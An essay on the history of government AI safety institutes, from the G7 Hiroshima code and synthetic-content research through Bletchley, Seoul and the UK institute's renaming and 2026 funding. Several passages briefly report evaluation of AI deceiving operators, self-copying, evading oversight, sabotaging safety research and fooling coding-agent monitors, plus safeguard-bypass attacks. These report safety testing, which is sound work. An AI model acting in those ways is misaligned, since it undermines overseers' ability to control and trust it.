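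Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, launched the network of institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, based on the Seoul Statement. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, the statement aims to speed up the science of AI safety and make the institutes' work compatible. It suggests that members might share research or develop evaluations together, but sets no specific goals. Germany and Italy signed it, but neither was among the members that the United States announced in September. That list added Kenya, for a total of nine countries and the EU.

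Members first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024, and the hosts organised the work into three tracks: managing risks from synthetic content, testing foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build other products), and assessing the risks of advanced systems. Only synthetic content came with a fundraising announcement, in which governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on it and related work.

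| Donor | Pledge in US dollars |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $7.2 million over four years |
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million in one financial year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| Omidyar Network | $1.5 million |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | About $1.4 million a year |

The announced total appears to include only one year of the South Korean pledge. It also includes money only loosely tied to research on synthetic content. The American money was for several kinds of AI work in countries that received US aid, and the Knight Foundation's was for protecting the quality of information in American states and cities. The clearest commitments were South Korea's and Australia's, which together came to about $3.2 million a year, a small fraction of the British institute's initial budget.

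Synthetic content is on the agenda more because of the hosts than because of the G7. On the day the G7's leaders released the Hiroshima code, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required the Commerce Department to report on ways of identifying synthetic content. The American institute, which was part of that department, ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. CSIS lists tools for authenticating digital content as one of the consortium's nine tasks. The Centre for Future Generations found that the American institute was researching how to detect deepfakes and that Singapore's was working on "content assurance", or making clear where AI content comes from.

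In 2024, OMFIF described the American AI safety institute as focused on detecting, tracking and possibly watermarking synthetic content. This description is the best counter-example to the idea that concern about disinformation never leads governments to build technical institutions, but it overstates the institute's focus on synthetic content. By that autumn, the institute's director had told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on testing their models, which is separate work done by different staff.

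### What the research involves

Researchers have three main ways of dealing with synthetic content, and all have serious weaknesses.

A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file. A camera or an AI tool computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a cryptographic key. Editing programs can add entries to the record. Anyone can then check the signature and see which tool made the file and what happened to it. An industry coalition called C2PA develops the best-known standard. However, a screenshot doesn't include the record, and many websites strip it out when people upload a picture. Most genuine photographs have no record either, so its absence proves very little.

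Watermarks hide a pattern in the content itself. In a method for text that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model chooses each word, and the software nudges the model towards the green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an ordinary text of T words should contain about T/2 green words, with a standard deviation of √T/2. For 200 words, that means about 100, give or take 7. A count of 140 would be more than five standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen by chance. However, rewriting the text weakens the pattern, and anyone running a downloaded model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

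Researchers can build a detector without the cooperation of the model's maker by training a classifier on real and synthetic examples. But because most content is real, even a fairly accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 pictures are synthetic, a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real pictures will flag 95 fakes and 495 real pictures, so only about one flag in six will be correct. Detectors also tend to do worse on images from new generators that were not represented in their training data.

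The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the American institute, reviewed these methods in a November 2024 report that Biden's order had requested. NIST concluded that no single technique was enough. The report also covers ways to stop AI tools from producing sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images of real people, which do harm even when viewers know they are fake.

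The subject had changed between Hiroshima and San Francisco. The G7's governments were worried that people would believe false things, while the institutes were working on how to tell whether a machine had made a file. The two problems overlap less than one might expect. A perfect watermark would not help anyone spot a false caption on a real photograph, and it would flag an AI-generated illustration that misled no one. Technical institutes could take up the G7's headline risk only after narrowing it to something engineers can measure.

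### After San Francisco

Synthetic content seems to have dropped out of the network's joint work. For the San Francisco meeting, members tried out their first joint test on a Meta model, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They ran two more in 2025, one on whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages and the other on whether AI agents leaked private information or helped with fraud and hacking. None of the three tested whether anyone could recognise a fake picture or recording.

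In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name mentions no danger, and it suits the testing track much better than the synthetic content track. By then the United States had a new administration and the British and American institutes had new names, so the change is weak evidence that members had lost interest in synthetic content specifically. Separately, Washington closed USAID in mid-2025, and probably little of the $3.8 million pledged reached researchers. South Korea and Australia had promised money through their own national research programmes, which do not depend on the network's name or agenda.

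### Does disinformation lead to codes instead of laboratories?

The Hiroshima Process suggests that when governments put disinformation first, they get codes of conduct, reporting schemes and a few research grants. A plausible reason is that a safety institute can test a model before release for knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen, but has no equivalent test for disinformation. A model that can write a convincing news report can also write a convincing false one, and a laboratory cannot easily observe whether people will see the false report and believe it. The British institute did some early work on disinformation, but had to simulate a social media setting to do it.

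Yet the Hiroshima code counts against this explanation. It covers biological weapons and self-replicating models as well as disinformation, and the same questionnaire deals with all of them. If the choice of risk determined the type of institution, the weapons at the top of the list should have led to something closer to a testing body. It seems more likely that the G7 wrote a code because it usually writes codes. It has no permanent secretariat or laboratories, and its members had already disagreed about common evaluation standards.

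That is only part of the answer, because the G7 can create stronger bodies when it wants to. In 1989 it founded the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. The task force has its own secretariat, and its members examine one another's laws and publicly name countries that fall short. Nothing about the G7 prevented it from setting up a similar arrangement to check AI companies' claims about watermarks.

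Several governments have also built technical bodies to deal with disinformation. France set up the agency Viginum in 2021 to investigate foreign manipulation campaigns online, and it employs data scientists as well as analysts. In 2024 Singapore opened the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, with S$50 million for developing tools to detect deepfakes and false claims. The government had given the same amount to the Digital Trust Centre, which became Singapore's safety institute. The disinformation bodies tend to study accounts, posts and files in circulation instead of testing AI models before release, and they are usually not part of the network of safety institutes.

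This supports another explanation, that other institutions were already responsible for the subject. When the G7 began its talks, the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Britain passed its Online Safety Act that October and put its communications regulator, Ofcom, in charge. The OECD took a similar approach to disinformation. DevelopmentAid's *More action needed to tackle disinformation and enhance transparency of online platforms* summarises an OECD report, based partly on a survey of 23 countries, that emphasises platforms' accountability and transparency. A minister who has a media regulator and a platform law has less reason to ask a new AI institute to handle disinformation.

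The United States fits this explanation well. It has no general federal law on how platforms handle disinformation, and its constitution leaves little room for one, so the work on synthetic content went to a standards agency and its new institute. Japan fits too, because the communications ministry kept responsibility for the subject. The explanation fits the other countries in the network less well. Australia has an online safety regulator that can order platforms to remove material, and South Korea has long had a body that reviews online content, yet these two governments made the clearest pledges for research on synthetic content. Existing regulators may have removed the need for a new authority, but governments still paid engineers to work on detection.

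## Loss of control and misuse: Bletchley and the UK AI Safety Institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the day after 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 had put disinformation first and produced a code of conduct, whereas Britain put misuse and loss of control first and founded a body that could test AI models. The declaration and the institute's founding document came a day apart and cover much the same ground. This looks like the best case for the idea that a headline risk shapes an institution, but it is hard to interpret because the British government hosted the summit, wrote the founding document and had already spent months hiring the institute's staff.

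### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government chose the headline risks weeks before the Bletchley summit. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the event, named misuse and loss of control as the two risks the summit would focus on. The government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other processes, including the G7's Hiroshima talks, the OECD and the Council of Europe.

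The agreed text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), opens with the benefits of AI. It turns to societal harms (diffuse harms such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy) in the third paragraph, before any mention of frontier AI. There the governments list human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the matters that need attention, add a sentence about deceptive content, and call all these issues "critically important". But the only action they take in that paragraph is to welcome the work of existing forums.

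The fourth paragraph, on frontier AI, lists misuse before control, as "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The governments are "especially concerned" about these risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and where frontier AI may "amplify risks such as disinformation". This wording ranks disinformation slightly lower, as an existing problem that AI could make worse. The governments then warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", in the same order. They keep that order later when they ask developers to be open about how they will prevent misuse and problems of control, with "the amplification of other risks" last.

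The Declaration's agenda for future work is about frontier AI, which suggests that this was the headline risk even though societal harms come first in the text. The agenda calls for a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for policies in each country that may include evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise in government. The Declaration does not require any country to found an institute.

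The Declaration refers to "issues of control" instead of "loss of control", the phrase the hosts had used in their introduction. Some governments may have insisted on the milder wording. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* reports that delegates considered current systems "relatively easily controlled" and no threat to humanity's existence. They were more worried about future models.

### The founding paper

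In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the new body an unusual mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would have three functions. It would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Early evaluations would probably cover four areas:

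- **Dual-use capabilities.** Testers would measure how much a model could help a malicious person with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, large disinformation campaigns or getting hold of weapons.
- **Societal impacts.** These include psychological effects, loss of privacy, biased answers, discrimination and damage to trust in institutions. Some of this work would have to wait until a model was in use, because it relies on usage data and reports of incidents.
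- **System safety and security.** Testers would attack a model's safeguards to find out how easily someone could get round them.
- **Loss of control.** Testers would look for the ability to deceive operators, to copy itself without help, or to adapt when people try to intervene.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Founding paper, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Named first among frontier risks | First evaluation priority, as "dual-use capabilities" |
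| Control | Named second, as "issues of control" | Fourth priority, as "loss of control" |
| Technical domains | Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Cybercrime and biology, plus chemistry and weapons |
| Disinformation | A risk that frontier AI may amplify | One form of misuse, under the first priority |
| Bias, privacy, discrimination | Acknowledged, with a welcome for work elsewhere | Second priority |
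| Weak safeguards | Not mentioned | Third priority |
| Unpredictability | Capabilities are "hard to predict" | The mission, to "minimise surprise" |
| National security | Not mentioned | A reason for having a government institute |
| Human rights, developing countries | Mentioned | Not mentioned |

The most specific match is in scope. Both texts cover highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems that could do serious harm, and the UK government wrote in the founding paper that the institute's scope "matches" the summit's. Scope determines which systems the institute will spend its time on, so this match matters more than shared adjectives would. Britain also presented the institute as its contribution to the safety-testing statement that some of the governments agreed to on 2 November.

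National security is the most important addition, and ministers used it to justify putting the testers inside government. Its absence from the Bletchley Declaration is unsurprising, since China also signed that text. The omissions are mostly language about development and rights, which an international declaration needs more than a British laboratory does.

The UK, as host, had told delegates that societal harms such as bias and discrimination were best addressed in other forums. Yet a day after the Declaration, it made them an evaluation priority for its own institute. If the headline risk had simply set the institute's mandate, we would expect the mandate to exclude them.

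The four priorities match the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) better than they match the Declaration. The Taskforce was a research team inside the British government that later became the institute. Its report, published on 30 October, announced short demonstrations for the delegates on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The first three themes became evaluation priorities, and the fourth is close to the institute's mission of minimising surprise, which the report already describes in almost exactly the words of the founding paper. So at least part of the institute's wording came straight from the Taskforce. Diplomats had softened "loss of control" at Bletchley, but it returned in the founding paper, which Britain could write alone.

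### Money

The institute's first funding predated the summit and originally had a different purpose. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a press release of 24 April 2023, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to give Britain its own capability in large AI models and encourage their use across the economy. The £100 million was for infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The plan already included safety, but mostly as a way to win public trust so that people and businesses would adopt the technology.

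When the Taskforce became the institute, it kept only its safety research and evaluations. The work on public services and national capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is therefore unclear how much of the original £100 million paid for safety work, although Donelan (2024), the minister responsible, later counted the whole sum as investment in the institute.

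The founding paper commits the government to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as a yearly amount for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute can show that it still needs the money, but it does not name the amount. The institute also got priority access to a £300 million network of public supercomputers, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. This access was valuable because some safety research requires running or retraining large models, which few researchers outside the AI companies could afford.

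### Staff and advisers

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023. At the time, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by the staff's combined years of experience in frontier AI research, which rose from 3 in June to 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. In April 2024, Donelan reported 168 years of experience and 30 technical experts, an average of under six years each.

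That way of counting fits the headline risk closely. Twenty years of work on employment discrimination would have added nothing to the total. The recruits came from organisations such as DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director. Jade Leung, who had worked on the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI, also joined and later became the institute's chief technology officer. Hogarth admitted that the government could not match the companies' pay and had to attract people with the mission.

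The first advisory board followed the same pattern. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), the board's seven members included two prominent safety researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and three national security officials, one of them the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The others were Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was helping to organise the summit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor who could speak about AI in medicine. No member came from a trade union or a civil rights group.

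The partner organisations were a little more varied. ARC Evals tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt, Apollo Research looked for deception, Trail of Bits was a cybersecurity firm, and Gryphon Scientific specialised in biological risks. The Taskforce also brought in two people from the Collective Intelligence Project to develop tests of social effects, and hired Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team. It therefore had some specialists in societal harms from the beginning, though far fewer than in misuse and loss of control.

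### No power to compel

The institute had no power to compel companies. According to the founding paper, it was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its access to unreleased models depended on a promise leading companies had made in June.

The reason for this was British policy. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called it "a point of principle" not to rush into regulation, because the government wanted to encourage innovation and did not yet understand the technology well enough to write laws for it. The headline risk cannot easily explain the outcome. Governments usually give more power to bodies that oversee very dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, so a summit about catastrophe might have been expected to lead to a strong regulator. Some of the summit's guests wanted to go further than the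 government. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, and that developers of some models might have to prove them safe before release. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

### Which came first?

Sunak announced the institute in a speech on 26 October, six days before the Declaration came out, so the Declaration did not cause it. The speech described the risks in roughly the order the Declaration would use: chemical and biological weapons, then terrorism and crime, and finally the loss of control over AI, which he called the most unlikely but most extreme case.

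The plan for the summit may still have influenced the Taskforce. Sunak announced in June 2023 that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety. Later that month, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research in the run-up to the summit as a key focus for the Taskforce. The Taskforce's press release in April had been mainly about growth and public services. In September the Taskforce added "Frontier" to its name, and by November it had handed over all its work except safety. The summit gave it a deadline and an audience, and the change would probably have been slower without them.

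But opinion on AI risk was already changing. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety had published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and company leaders, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak quoted it in his October speech, and the centre became one of the Taskforce's partners. Concern about extinction could have led ministers both to plan the summit and to change the Taskforce's work, in which case neither decision caused the other.

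There is also good evidence that the Taskforce influenced the summit. Clifford was both vice-chair of the Taskforce's board and the prime minister's joint representative for the summit. The Taskforce and summit teams held senior-level meetings with more than 30 countries before the event. Bengio and Christiano, both Taskforce advisers, reviewed the UK government's discussion paper for delegates, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). But the reviewers also included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about predictions of catastrophe.

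In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers said the discussion paper and the Taskforce's demonstrations had informed the delegates, who recognised three of the demonstrations' four themes as "particularly pressing": misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability. Participants had "a range of views" about priorities on wider social issues, which included the fourth theme.

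This is limited evidence, because the hosts wrote the account and had every reason to report that their demonstrations had worked. The demonstrations also took place on the day the Declaration appeared, when diplomats must already have settled its wording, and the discussion paper had come out only a week earlier. The meetings in the preceding months were more likely to have affected the text. Even there, the other governments may have accepted Britain's emphasis because they shared it, or because a non-binding declaration required little of them.

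It seems most likely that the same small group of British ministers, officials and advisers chose the summit's theme and designed the institute, and that the two projects reinforced each other. The choice of headline risk probably did affect the institute, by turning a team with several purposes into one with a single purpose. But the British government had adopted that headline risk before it became the focus of international talks, and could have made the same change without holding the summit.

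### Did frontier risk displace present harms?

Critics objected to the headline risk before the summit began. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter coordinated by the campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and union federations from the United States and Europe, complained that the summit had marginalised the people AI affected most, according to excerpts in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* quotes the letter's examples of harm "in the here and now", which included workers losing their jobs because of an algorithm, lenders profiling people by identity or postcode, and discredited methods of predictive policing.

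Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar point in London on the first day of the summit. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan, she asked, is that not existential for him? CSIS noted that most of the civil society groups in town for the summit met separately at the British Library because they were not invited.

Others suspected that the choice of risk suited the companies. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Four AI companies had launched an industry group that July and defined frontier models as those that exceeded the most advanced ones already available, which left out everything on the market. Strait's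 objection applies to that definition but not really to the government's definition for the summit, which also included models that matched the most advanced.

The government replied that it was dividing up the work. In its introduction to the summit, it said the focus was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", which other international processes and domestic regulators were already handling. After the summit, the chair's summary said that participants wanted present harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and that work on one did not exclude work on the other.

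That reply would be convincing if attention and skilled staff were unlimited, but the institute's early output suggests they were limited. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth announced the institute's first detailed results, from tests on publicly available models. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, which correspond to all of the institute's four evaluation priorities except societal impacts. The testers found that even basic tricks could get past the models' safeguards.

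An innocent explanation for the gap is that discrimination, like the effects of disinformation, may become visible only after many people have used a system. Under the founding paper, part of the societal work was to be done after release. The institute also began to fund such research. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Donelan announced up to £8.5 million in grants for studying how to protect society from AI's risks, as Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reported. Still, work on the headline risks appeared first.

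In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued that government policy had tilted too far towards a narrow view of safety. Its main worry was that Britain would miss the economic benefits of AI. It thought fears for human survival were exaggerated and wanted faster action on cybercrime, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation. But it also called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and thought it naive to rely on a few companies' voluntary promises.

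Donelan replied that the government had invested more than £3.5 billion in AI over a decade, of which the institute's £100 million was about 3 per cent. This is a strong answer to the charge that safety had crowded out growth, but a much weaker one to the unions and rights groups, because most of the remaining money went to computing, skills and industry. She also promised that the institute would appoint experts on the social side of AI as it grew.

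The summit may have taken something away from work on present harms, but this is difficult to establish. In early September 2023, at about the time it renamed the Taskforce, the government disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose work included bias. The timing is suggestive, but it is not evidence that one decision led to the other, and the centre itself continued. Safety institutes also could not have fixed most of the harms in the open letter. An employer who dismisses people by algorithm, for example, may use quite simple software, and those workers need employment law and a regulator to enforce it. The critics' strongest complaint was therefore about which harms ministers focused on and who was invited to make a case to them.

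The institute's lack of power mattered more as models spread. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. A minister had just told MPs that existing rules covered AI at the point of use, and that a new law let the government bring unregulated chatbots under its rules on illegal content. The institute was advisory, so it could not have blocked Grok however well it had tested it. Focusing the Bletchley summit on sexual images would not have changed that unless ministers had also dropped their objection to regulating.

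### The International AI Safety Report

The summit's clearest institutional product was a scientific report. Sunak had proposed a panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a review of the science of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. Leading academics would write the report, a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them, and the new British institute would provide the secretariat. The report would summarise existing research without recommending policies.

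The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI is better evidence of a communiqué's influence than the institute is. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of frontier risks, and the report does that. Britain started the report and supplied the staff, but thirty countries, the EU and the UN took part in the interim edition of May 2024.

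The early editions covered more than the summit's headline risks. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), sent the first full edition to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, about two weeks before he renamed the institute. That edition covered general-purpose AI as a whole and divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control was one of several malfunctions, alongside bias and unreliable answers, and the systemic risks included job losses, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. A report that had to satisfy thirty governments and a varied group of academics could hardly have covered only loss of control and misuse.

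A second full edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It focused more narrowly on emerging risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities. It still covered cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy, but bias, copyright and the environment no longer had their own sections. This brought the report closer to the Bletchley agenda while its sponsors' summits were moving away from safety as a headline. The scope may have narrowed partly because the UN was setting up its own scientific panel with a wider remit, which left the older report free to specialise.

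### The Seoul ministerial statement

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a statement in Seoul, separate from the one that launched the network of institutes. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not join. The statement's title added innovation and inclusivity to safety, but its treatment of risk followed the Declaration, with misuse first and loss of control second.

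The Seoul ministers' wording was much more exact than the Declaration's. The Declaration had mentioned biotechnology and "issues of control". The ministers described models that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by deception, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. They also planned to work out thresholds at which such abilities would make a model's risks severe unless reduced.

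Those additions resemble the institute's vocabulary more than the Declaration's. Under loss of control, the founding paper had listed the abilities to test for as deceiving operators, self-copying and adapting to human intervention. The Taskforce had used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" even earlier, in September 2023, to describe what its partner ARC Evals tested for at OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight months later, after passing through the Taskforce and the institute, the evaluator's technical term appeared in a text that ministers from four continents and the Pacific had agreed. The Seoul wording is some of the best evidence that an institution can shape how governments describe the headline risk.

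## Biological and cyber threats: Britain's change from safety to security

On 14 February 2025, nine months after the Seoul ministerial statement, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The new name suggested a focus on stopping people from using AI to make weapons, break into computers or commit fraud. The institute's research changed much less than its name, and its work on loss of control seems to have grown. In October 2026 the government promised £415 million for AI security, most of it for defences against biological and cyber threats. A month later the institute's directors warned the prime minister that people might lose control of AI.

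### The statement of February 2025

The technology secretary announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the Paris summit ended, and explained it to Parliament ten days later. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told MPs that the institute worked on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

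He also said that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". His department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing it, and through separate work on AI assurance.

The renaming removed bias from the mandate. Bias was one of the founding paper's evaluation priorities, though the team had barely begun to work on it. Kyle was therefore only half right to present the new name as no change, reflecting priorities the team had "always focussed on". Freedom of speech had never been one of the priorities, so it is odd that he felt the need to rule it out. He may have had an American audience in mind. At the same conference in Munich, on the day of the announcement, the American vice-president, JD Vance, accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing free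 speech.

The partners Kyle named came from defence and intelligence: the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is the Ministry of Defence's research organisation; the Laboratory for AI Security Research; and the wider national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre. These partners overlap. The cyber centre is part of GCHQ, and according to The Digital Insider, GCHQ, the cyber centre and the defence laboratory were all among the main participants in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, alongside universities such as Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The institute already had a link with intelligence in 2023, when GCHQ's director sat on its first advisory board.

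The new criminal misuse team was a clearer change. It would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on crimes that threaten people in Britain. The founding paper's examples of misuse had included neither fraud nor child sexual abuse. A police ministry also needs different research than a defence laboratory does, such as studies of how far a chatbot can help a fraudster write to a thousand victims at once.

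Kyle's statement still covered loss of control, though he did not use the phrase. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report to say that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and told MPs that the institute would be critical to dealing with this. The report was a product of the Bletchley summit, so Kyle was using the work of one Bletchley institution to justify keeping part of another's, while he was trying to make the institute sound more like a security agency.

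The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw a larger change. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued that the partnership with the defence laboratory signalled a turn towards using frontier AI in the military and intelligence services. It warned that such systems could threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. The British institute has since published tests and research on safeguards, not weapons or intelligence tools. The prediction therefore looks wrong about the institute itself, though outsiders cannot see what its partners do with the results.

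Diplomacy explains the timing of the renaming better than its content. The Paris summit had emphasised opportunity, and Britain declined to sign its final statement, partly because the text dealt too little with national security. If the institute had followed the summit's emphasis, it would have moved towards growth and public services. Kyle did tie the new name to growth, arguing that Britain would not get the prosperity it hoped for from AI unless it reduced the risks, but the institute was not asked to promote AI. The government had also turned to security before Paris, announcing the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 in a speech about Russian cyberattacks. Technical findings seem to have mattered least. Kyle cited no new test result, and the one piece of science he used supported work on loss of control, which the new name obscured. The most likely cause is political.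 A government that wanted both economic growth and good relations with Washington, which renamed its own institute four months later, had reasons to prefer "security" to "safety".

### What survived in the research

The AI Security Institute now lists seven example research areas. The table pairs each with work the institute has published or funded since it was renamed.

| Research area | Main question | Example since February 2025 |
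|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much can AI help with cyberattacks? | Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
| Safeguards | How well do protections against misuse work? | An automated attack that gets past the best-defended systems |
| Alignment | Do AI systems reliably behave as intended? | Tests of whether models would sabotage safety research |
| Control | Can people oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned? | Stress tests of software that monitors coding agents |
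| Autonomy | Can AI systems do AI research, copy themselves or evade control? | RepliBench, a set of tests for self-copying |
| Human influence | Could AI change people's views and reduce their autonomy? | A study of how models persuade people |
| Societal resilience | How can society cope as AI spreads? | Twenty grants for research on systemic safety |

Three of the seven areas (alignment, control and autonomy) are about loss of control, the subject Kyle mentioned last. Bias and discrimination are absent, as he had promised. More surprisingly, so are chemical and biological weapons, the first threat he named. The AI Security Institute does still work on them, and in October 2026 it published two studies of AI tools for biology. But these were its only blog posts on the subject since the renaming, whereas it published at least nine on cyber capabilities in 2026 alone. Publication is a poor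 measure of its work on biology, though, because a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could help an attacker.

Grants give a better idea of priorities. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. New partners brought the total to £27 million, so some of the money did not come from the British taxpayer. The systemic safety grants that Britain had announced at the Seoul summit went to 20 projects in April 2025. Each could receive up to £200,000, so this first round was worth at most £4 million. Britain was still funding societal research, but the alignment fund was nearly seven times as large as that round.

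The institute also kept studying how AI influences people, and this work produced some of its most visible results. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with 19 models. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Another study examined whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. In 2026 the team studied flattery and found that the wording of a user's question affects how readily a model agrees. It also tested, in five languages, whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. This research is close to the G7's original worry about disinformation. It weakens the argument that a laboratory cannot test for that danger, although an experiment with volunteers still leaves out how false claims spread from one person to the next.

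The institute also worked on the new subjects. In 2025 it published its plans for tracking how criminals use AI and an account of its work against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It later developed a way to measure how much models help with fraud and cybercrime. None of this work seems to have displaced the older research.

The institute reports having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in April 2024. Adam Beaumont, its director at the end of 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, a background that fit the institute's new name. But the backgrounds of his successor, Henry de Zoete, and the two research directors could suit a safety institute or a security institute equally well. De Zoete is a technology investor and former adviser to the prime minister, and the research directors come from an Oxford psychology laboratory and Google DeepMind.

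This record supports path dependence, since the institute's staff and tests were just as useful under its new name. Many of the tests also serve both safety and security. For example, a model that can hack into a computer for a criminal may also be able to escape the computer it runs on.

### The October 2026 package

The government greatly increased funding for work on biological and cyber threats twenty months after the renaming. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), released four days before the Budget, lists four programmes under AI security.

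| Programme | Amount | Share of £415 million |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | 40% |
| AI Security Institute, additional funding | £120 million | 29% |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | 17% |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 14% |

Together, the two cyber programmes get about 31 per cent, slightly more than the institute. In November, the prime minister's office gave a larger Budget figure of £500 million, but that also covered the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's £120 million is nearly twice its present yearly funding. HM Treasury announced it as a single sum, so its effect depends on how quickly it is spent. Over three years, for example, it would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60 per cent.

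Most of the money is for using AI to defend the country, not for testing AI. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to improve cyber defences and includes a £25 million fund for British companies. The vulnerability centre will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, ideally finding them before attackers do.

The biosecurity money follows the same approach. Of the £165 million, £65 million is for strengthening surveillance and developing medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the most dangerous pathogens. The other £100 million is for an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the lab "a major new global institution".

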